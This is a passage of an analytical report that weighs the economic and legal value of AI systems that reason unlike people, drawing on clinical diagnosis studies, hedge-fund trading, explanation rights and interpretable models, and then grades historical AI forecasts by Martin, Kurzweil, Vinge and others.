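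Medicine provides the best example of a useful difference, and a warning that it may not last. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five language models written descriptions of 2,133 patients whom doctors had also diagnosed. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list of five, an individual doctor included it in 30 to 38% of cases. The team then pooled the lists by giving each diagnosis a full point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on, with more weight for more accurate sources.

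Suppose one doctor lists flu and then malaria, another lists typhoid and then malaria, and a model lists malaria and then dengue. With equal weights, malaria wins with 2 points, although neither doctor put it first. Flu and typhoid get 1 point each, and dengue gets half a point.

This rule doesn't require knowing whom to trust. There are tens of thousands of possible disorders, so wrong diagnoses tend to differ while right ones match. With only two possible answers, everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. Lists that combined diagnoses from doctors and models were better than lists from either group alone. Even adding a model that was less accurate than the average doctor usually improved the result slightly, which is good evidence that different errors can be valuable in themselves. However, an editorial board chose the cases partly for their teaching value, and the models date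 from 2024 or earlier.

A stronger model may leave nothing for the doctors to add. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed 36 of 40 cases correctly, while most of the senior doctors were right in 23. The model was also right in all 23, so always choosing correctly between its answer and theirs would have produced no more correct diagnoses than the model alone. With the model's help, most of the senior doctors were right in 33 cases. The model was clearly valuable because it was more accurate than the doctors, not because its errors differed from theirs.

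Doctors do not always benefit from using a machine that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without one had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

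### A whisky planner and a hedge fund

The best early example of Martin's kind of wealth came from Scotch whisky. Lemley described in Discover how United Distillers and Vintners managed 7 million casks holding 60 whisky recipes. Each week the company had to get about 20,000 casks to its bottling plants without moving too many others out of the way. Five full-time employees used to plan this, partly by instinct. A genetic algorithm that bred each plan through about 200 generations let one person do the job with a few keystrokes. Lemley reported that warehouse efficiency nearly doubled.

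If the figures are right, the planner shows that a company can profit from a plan without knowing why it is good. But the evidence is weak. The only person Lemley quotes about the planner is Akeel Al-Attar, whose firm sold the software, and Lemley does not explain how anyone measured efficiency.

The example is even weaker evidence that thinking differently made the machine more valuable. The company needed four fewer planners because a machine did their work, as with any automation, and its plans may have been better because it tested far more of them than five people could. A human planner with thousands of years to compare plans might have reached similar ones by human methods. The scheduling formula that AlphaEvolve found for Google saved computing resources even though any engineer could read it, so an evolved solution can be valuable without being hard to understand.

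Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, is a stronger case. Before fees, its Medallion fund earned an average of 66% a year and had no losing year in 31 years, according to *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020). The professor in the title, Bradford Cornell, who teaches finance, compared seeing the figures to watching the sun rise in the west. Physics World reports that investors still made 39% a year after fees of 5% of the money invested and 44% of the profits.

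In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman writes that by 1997 the staff of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies could not fully explain more than half the patterns they were finding. They traded on them anyway if the statistics were strong enough. When a pattern makes obvious sense, other traders find it and compete until it stops being profitable, whereas one that seems senseless may last for years. Thinking differently is worth money in this case, because the firm would earn less if its rivals thought the same way.

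Ignorance also does unusually little harm in trading. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, one of the firm's leaders, as saying that it was right on 50.75% of its trades. At those odds, someone who wins or loses £1 on each bet makes 1.5p per bet on average. A million unrelated bets would bring in about £15,000, and luck would rarely change that by more than £2,000 or £3,000. The bettor does not have to understand any single bet, and soon finds out if the odds have changed.

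The fund's returns are much better evidence than the whisky figures, but nobody outside the firm can tell how much of the money came from the unexplained patterns. According to a CFA Institute review, Zuckerman's book reveals little of the method because the fund's success depends on secrecy. The patterns may not have been very alien. *Non-Intuitive Lessons From the Man Who Solved the Market* (A Wealth of Common Sense, 2019) quotes Penavic, one of the firm's researchers, as saying, "What you're really modeling is human behavior". He thought people were most predictable when they panicked. On that account, the machines found regularities in human behavior that people had not noticed, and only an explanation was missing.

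This kind of value also disappears when everyone has the same machine. Renaissance profited from methods that its competitors lacked. If every fund rented the same model, it would give none of them an advantage, even if it still thought unlike people, and they might all lose money on the same mistake.

### What customers pay for

The companies that earn the most from direct sales of AI sell something much more familiar. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, was close to $70 billion. The company's finance chief had put a similar measure at over $20 billion for 2025. In August Reuters reported, citing a single unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures are uncertain, and neither measures profit.

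Customers use these companies' models mostly for work that people already did, which doesn't require the models to have ideas that people lack. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that writing accounted for about 40% of work-related messages in mid-2025, and that most of those requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user had supplied. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that programming and related tasks made up more than a third of conversations with Claude, and its own engineers now use Claude to write most of their code.

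Machines that work in familiar ways have practical advantages. An office worker can give a language model instructions in plain English and judge the letter it produces, and an engineer can read its code and correct it. If a machine's methods and results were wholly foreign, people would need new ways to organize their work around it and check what it did. The more easily a machine's work fits in with what people already do, the sooner they are likely to pay for it.

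This does not prove that difference is worthless. Customers pay for the output, and a model may produce a very human letter or program by methods no person would use. Claude, for example, adds 36 and 59 in a way no person would. Difference may also have value in advertising. Google and Meta earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year from advertising, and they use trained networks to predict which advertisement someone will click on. No human does that job, and nobody could state all the patterns involved. But advertising made both companies rich before these networks existed, so not all of that money is due to the networks.

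Firms that buy AI have so far gained less from it than firms that sell it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. More code creates wealth only if somebody wants the programs. These results are a reason to doubt that AI of any kind will bring quick riches, but they are little evidence of whether machines that think less like people would do better.

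### The legal cost of not understanding

The law is stricter about explaining decisions that affect people than decisions about where to move whisky casks. A machine that its owner cannot follow may therefore cost more to use for decisions about people.

In the European Union, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice set out what this means in February 2025, after an Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claimed the information was a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to weigh that claim against her rights.

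The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. But an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people the right to know the specific reasons a lender refused them credit. Under that law's rules, a lender cannot simply reply that the applicant's score was too low.

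These duties do not ban machines that nobody fully understands. A bank could rerun an application through its network, changing one detail at a time, and find, for example, that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £31,000 instead of £28,000. The EU court suggested that this kind of information might be enough. It may be all the applicant needs, although it does not show why the network required a higher income or whether it should have.

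### Whether a readable model would do as well

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that owners often gain nothing by using models that people cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that when data come as meaningful items such as age, income and past convictions, a simple model that people can read often predicts as well as a complicated one.

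Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will be arrested again. It can take more than 130 pieces of information about someone. Rudin and her colleagues produced a model with three rules that was about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicts another arrest within two years if the defendant

- is a man aged 18 to 20,
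- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, or
- has more than three previous offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A defendant can check each item and object if one is wrong, which is much harder with a secret formula.

Rudin also objects to explaining an unreadable model with a second, simpler one. If the simpler model always gave the same answers, it could replace the original. If it matches the original only 90% of the time, its explanation may be wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. She thinks a readable model probably exists in most such cases, because many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. Companies have little reason to look for it, since they can charge more for a secret model than for a three-line model that anyone can copy.

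If Rudin is right about a task, the public gains nothing from an opaque model that reasons differently from people, even if its seller profits. The obvious objection is that her evidence comes mainly from tasks with a few meaningful inputs. Nobody has written a short list of rules that plays Go as well as KataGo or translates a novel. Rudin answers that researchers have also built more readable models for images, such as ones that classify a bird by pointing to parts that resemble earlier examples. But those models still depend on a trained network to judge resemblance, so they are only partly readable. Matching COMPAS is also not very impressive, since it is wrong about one defendant in three. Perhaps no model, simple or complicated, can predict arrests well from such data.

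In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London objects to the demand for understanding. He thinks that careful tests of whether a system works matter more than an account of why, particularly in fields such as medicine where theories are often wrong. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. This is a good defence of machines whose results people can check, which would include Medallion's trades. It is less useful for lending, because a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

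## How the predictions have turned out

Anyone grading an old forecast must first decide what its words mean, when it was due and what evidence would settle it. Deciding these things after seeing the outcome can make almost any forecaster look good or bad. According to Lemley, for example, Martin expected breeding factories "in as little as 10 years". If that was a deadline, it passed in 2011, but if it was only the earliest possible date, the forecast had no deadline and could never be proved wrong.

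Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found few. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, and the facts needed to check the others were sometimes hard to find. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. He also usually had nothing to compare a forecast with, so he could not tell whether an accurate one showed skill or had been easy to make.

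One way to deal with vague wording is to grade a forecast twice. A strict grader requires everything in it to have come true on time. A lenient grader gives credit if roughly the right thing happened, even if a few years late or in another form. If the two grades are far apart, the wording left a lot open to interpretation. In 1949 the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein predicted space travel "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", and the first person went into space twelve years later. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a study in which the consultancy Arb Research nevertheless marked this prediction as incorrect. One reader objected to the grade, which is fair only if Heinlein meant travel for large numbers of people.

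Graders also have to consider how they heard of a forecaster. Suppose a thousand people each make ten predictions, all as likely to be right as wrong. By luck alone, about one of them will get all ten right, and newspapers will want to interview that person. It is safer to choose forecasters for a reason other than their success and then count everything they predicted.

### Four grades for one claim

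Martin's claim that people will not understand the machines could mean several things, and they get different grades.

| Reading | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|
| People who use the machines will not understand them | True, but already true in 2001 |
| Experts will often be unable to follow a result when it appears | True |
| Experts will be unable to explain most of what the machines do, even after years of study | True so far of large language models, false of some small networks |
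| No human being will ever be able to understand the machines | Unproven |

Mathematicians' difficulties with the Riemann proof support the prediction that experts will struggle. This prediction is more informative than one about ordinary users. Martin's clients would have learned nothing from a forecast about ordinary users, because most people who used a computer in 2001 could not have explained how it worked.

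The claim that nobody will ever understand the machines is hard to test. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) shows how to draw a testable prediction from a similar claim, the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that people can never understand what it is like to be a bat. If Nagel is right, a conversation in a shared language between people and bats that had become much more intelligent would at some point reach an impasse, because neither side could convey what its experience was like.

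In the equivalent test for machines, a capable machine would patiently try to teach people some of its reasoning. If it failed with everyone, however long they studied, that would be evidence for the strongest reading. Nobody seems to have run such a test. Grandmasters have studied AlphaZero's concepts, but the researchers had kept only concepts that looked teachable, so that study was not a test of this kind.

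Armstrong and Sotala warn graders against choosing a mild version of a claim they like or an extreme version of one they dislike. It is tempting to do this with Martin's claim because Lemley's wording is stronger.

### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of when machines will match people are easier to compare, because many include a date. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2005 and 2030" would become 2017. If someone gave a date only for a slightly less capable machine, or a much more capable one, he used that date unchanged.

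The forecasters' dates often differed by fifty years. Just over a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the time of the prediction, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to make the work seem important but too far away to check during the forecaster's current career. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan, so Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

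Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each counted as an expert in one place and a non-expert in another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them.

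| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although each is small. People working on general AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because they knew more about it or because optimists are more likely to choose that work.

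The people in the database were not a representative sample of those who thought about AI. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in an edited version came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people a single interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Muehlhauser also checked the original texts and found that writers often exaggerate how wild the early predictions were. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a failed forecast of human-level AI, but in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs involving rough surroundings or face-to-face dealings with others. In 1970 Life magazine quoted another pioneer,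 Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Some forecasters were much too early. In 1959 Good estimated that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that machines would lead an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 guess.

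Computer scientists as a group were more cautious than Good. In a 1972 survey of 67 people working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The most optimistic group was wrong, and most people would say the middle group was too, since its period ended in 2022. The largest group may still be right.

### Famous forecasters and their scores

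Expertise was a poor guide to who would be right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases. The scientists behind the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, had excellent credentials, but their predictions were wildly inaccurate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was an outsider when he attacked the field's methods in 1965, but he was right about much of it, including the trouble computers would have with ambiguity. Muehlhauser agreed after reading Dreyfus's report. Dreyfus was also overconfident. He concluded that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines, and suggested looking beyond digital computers in the long run.

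Armstrong and colleagues also tested the predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil made in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They split these into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who worked through the list in random order and counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues thought this record was impressive because many of the predictions were specific. They were less impressed by Kurzweil's own assessments, in which he scored himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

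Kurzweil became famous partly for his forecasts, so Karnofsky looked for people who had become famous for something else. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein, and had Arb Research grade predictions from their non-fiction. Arb searched 475 files containing about a third of that non-fiction. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky leaves out the ambiguous cases, and counting them would change the percentages.

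| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Score if ambiguous cases are wrong | Score without them | Score if they are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 35% | 44% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 40% | 47% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 28% | 32% | 39% |

Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something no trend suggested. Of the predictions rated 4 or 5, leaving out the ambiguous ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Some of Heinlein's successes were very easy, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel. Another was guaranteed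 because he predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it.

Karnofsky concludes that the three writers' record was "fine", though he admits there is no agreed standard for judging it. He had a stake in the answer, because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and a common reply was that nobody can forecast that far ahead.

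The software engineer Dan Luu disagreed with him in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, which Linch (2022) shared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough to check. He put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3% and the business forecaster Patrick Dixon's at 10%. Several others' predictions were too vague to score. For comparison, he added a few people he remembered as good forecasters, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right.

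Luu thought the futurists did badly because they applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything and did not learn from their mistakes, while the better forecasters knew their subjects in detail. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than his figures for the futurists, because he chose the better forecasters knowing that they had done well. One of them, Yegge, was also mostly predicting the next five to ten years in his own industry.

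### Why the graders disagree

Kurzweil's record shows how much the grader matters, because several people have assessed it.

| Assessment | Predictions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's own | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% |
| A follow-up in 2020 | His 1999 predictions for 2019 | Roughly a quarter of those with a clear verdict |
| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% |

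The scores differ partly because people graded different predictions. The follow-up covered twenty years instead of ten, which left more time for Kurzweil's assumptions about growth to go wrong. But Luu used a list that Kurzweil's admirers had cited as evidence of his 86%, so most of the gap between Luu's score and that figure must come from how generously people graded. The 42% that the nine volunteers gave Kurzweil also includes partial credit, and would have been 27% if they had counted only statements they considered plainly true.

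Karnofsky wanted to know whether a thoughtful person can say anything useful about the distant future, while Luu wanted to know which methods deserve trust. A forecaster who gets 45% of surprising predictions right knows something, but anyone who relied on all of them would be wrong more often than right. *The Year 2000*, a book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, scored about 45%. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, because he believes they were 90 to 95% sure of their predictions. Karnofsky agrees that such forecasters were overconfident but thinks their hit rate was respectable.

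*Futurism's Track Record* suggests that futurists have been much better at predicting what will become technically possible than when, and poor at predicting the effects on society. Martin's predictions fit this pattern fairly well. A grader who ignores dates will therefore give futurists higher marks than one who considers them.

### Martin's scorecard

Martin's reputation as a forecaster rested largely on *The Wired Society*. Lemley lists eight things that Martin expected millions of people to do over networks by 2000, including sending email, taking classes, paying taxes and planning holidays. Most of this had happened by 2000, so the forecast was largely right even by a fairly strict standard.

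The eight predictions on the list count as one success, however, because they all follow from the idea that ordinary people would have networked computers. Lemley picked these examples from a whole book and mentions no failures. He also credits Martin with foreseeing computers in everyone's pockets, which was still far from true in 2000 but much closer fifteen years later.

Nobody seems to have published grades for Martin's forecasts about alien intelligence, so the grades below are this report's own. Another grader might reasonably grade some forecasts differently.

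| Forecast | Strict grade | Lenient grade |
|---|---|---|
| Breeding factories as big as a car plant within about ten years | False | Partly true, but late |
| An explosion in neural networks | True | True |
| Machines vastly superior to people, but only in narrow ways | False | Partly true |
| Imitating human thought is a false promise | False | Partly true |
| Machines work in ways people cannot understand | Unproven | True |
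| People will always keep control, because machines lack general intelligence | Reason false, outcome undecided | Outcome undecided |

There were no breeding factories in 2011. Enormous buildings full of parallel processors now produce software that people use over the internet, much as Martin described. He expected them to breed programs, but they mostly train neural networks by correcting errors. AlphaEvolve does breed programs, but it relies on a trained language model to write the variants.

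His best forecast about machine intelligence was the explosion in neural networks. But he said it would be closely linked to the rise of evolutionary computation, and the forecast is false if it includes that link.

Martin's forecast that machines would be superior only in narrow ways was less bold than it sounds. The Los Angeles Times article *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* describes a 1999 conference about the superhuman machines that Kurzweil and Moravec expected. The organiser, Rob Kling, objected that companies decide which machines exist, and industry wanted machines for specific, limited tasks. Martin's forecast would probably rate no higher than 3 on Arb's scale, meaning speculative but in line with existing trends.

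The forecast held for about twenty years. Since then, companies have made fortunes from language models that write letters, translate, program and prove theorems, so machines are no longer limited to narrow areas. They still far outperform people only at some tasks, so a lenient grade for the forecast is "partly true". But Martin's comparison with savants assumed that machines would have little general competence, which is no longer the case.

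Martin was also wrong to dismiss the imitation of human thought. Developers built the most widely useful AI systems by training them to predict what people write. He deserves some credit because the methods he had in mind failed, and nobody programmed the abilities of today's language models by hand. AlphaZero supports his view better, since it surpassed people at chess without training on human games.

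A much earlier forecast than Martin's was more exact about whether people would understand the machines. Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer. In such a machine, he said, "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions", and one could say only what a group of them did together. This is a good description of a trained neural network. Unlike Martin, Shannon gave a reason other than speed why people would find the machine hard to explain. He also expected it to be very difficult to invent, but training has largely spared engineers from working out the connections themselves.

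Nobody can yet judge Martin's forecast that people will always keep control. A permanent loss of control would refute it, but no number of years without one can confirm it. Temporary failures don't refute it, because Martin expected mistakes and predicted only that people would correct them. His argument for the forecast relied on machines staying narrow, and they have not, so if people do keep control, it will be for some other reason.

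Martin did better at predicting everyday conveniences. People now unlock their phones with their faces and pay for parking by phone, and many wallets have become thinner as a result. But public pay phones, which he expected to recognise callers and bill them, have mostly disappeared. His predictions about conveniences were fairly easy to make, though, because face-recognition programs already existed at the time.

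### Vinge's thirty years

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Another writer had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023. He meant an intelligence that would drive progress much faster than people can, leading to "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". That had not happened by then, so the forecast failed if graded strictly. His wider range is still open for another four years, but Armstrong's method of taking the midpoint would record it as a failed forecast for 2017.

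Vinge's prediction is hard to grade leniently because it is unclear what should count. Besides superhuman computers, he allowed for networks that "wake up" together with their users, people who become superhumanly intelligent by working closely with computers, and biological improvements to the brain. He also thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test available in 1993. If that counts, the event had already happened by then, although he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005.

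Vinge's distinction between weakly and strongly superhuman minds is more useful. A weakly superhuman mind would be like a human one but much faster, while a strongly superhuman mind would be better in some deeper way. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. By this standard, a machine that finds a proof by familiar methods in a few days is at most weakly superhuman in mathematics. Vinge thought the best guesses about the future would come from considering the strong kind, but nobody has shown that any current system is strongly superhuman.

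Vinge also said that if he was wrong, improvements in computer hardware would slow in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further progress. Speed gains in single processors did slow around then, but engineers kept increasing total computing power by running more processors in parallel. AI now does some of the work of developing AI, although the estimates by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that no runaway had begun by mid-2026.

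### When experts expect too little

Forecasters like Good expected too much too soon, but recent panels may have made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it said recent results on standard tests suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

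The panel could still be right about human-level AI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the institute reported a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. To qualify, a system would have to do better than 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. AI could do much better on tests than the experts expect and still take decades to reach that standard.

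In an earlier comparison, Levermore (2023) checked progress in AI against expert predictions from a 2016 survey. AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, but more slowly in playing games and in robotics. Moving all the predicted dates earlier would therefore have improved some forecasts and made others worse.
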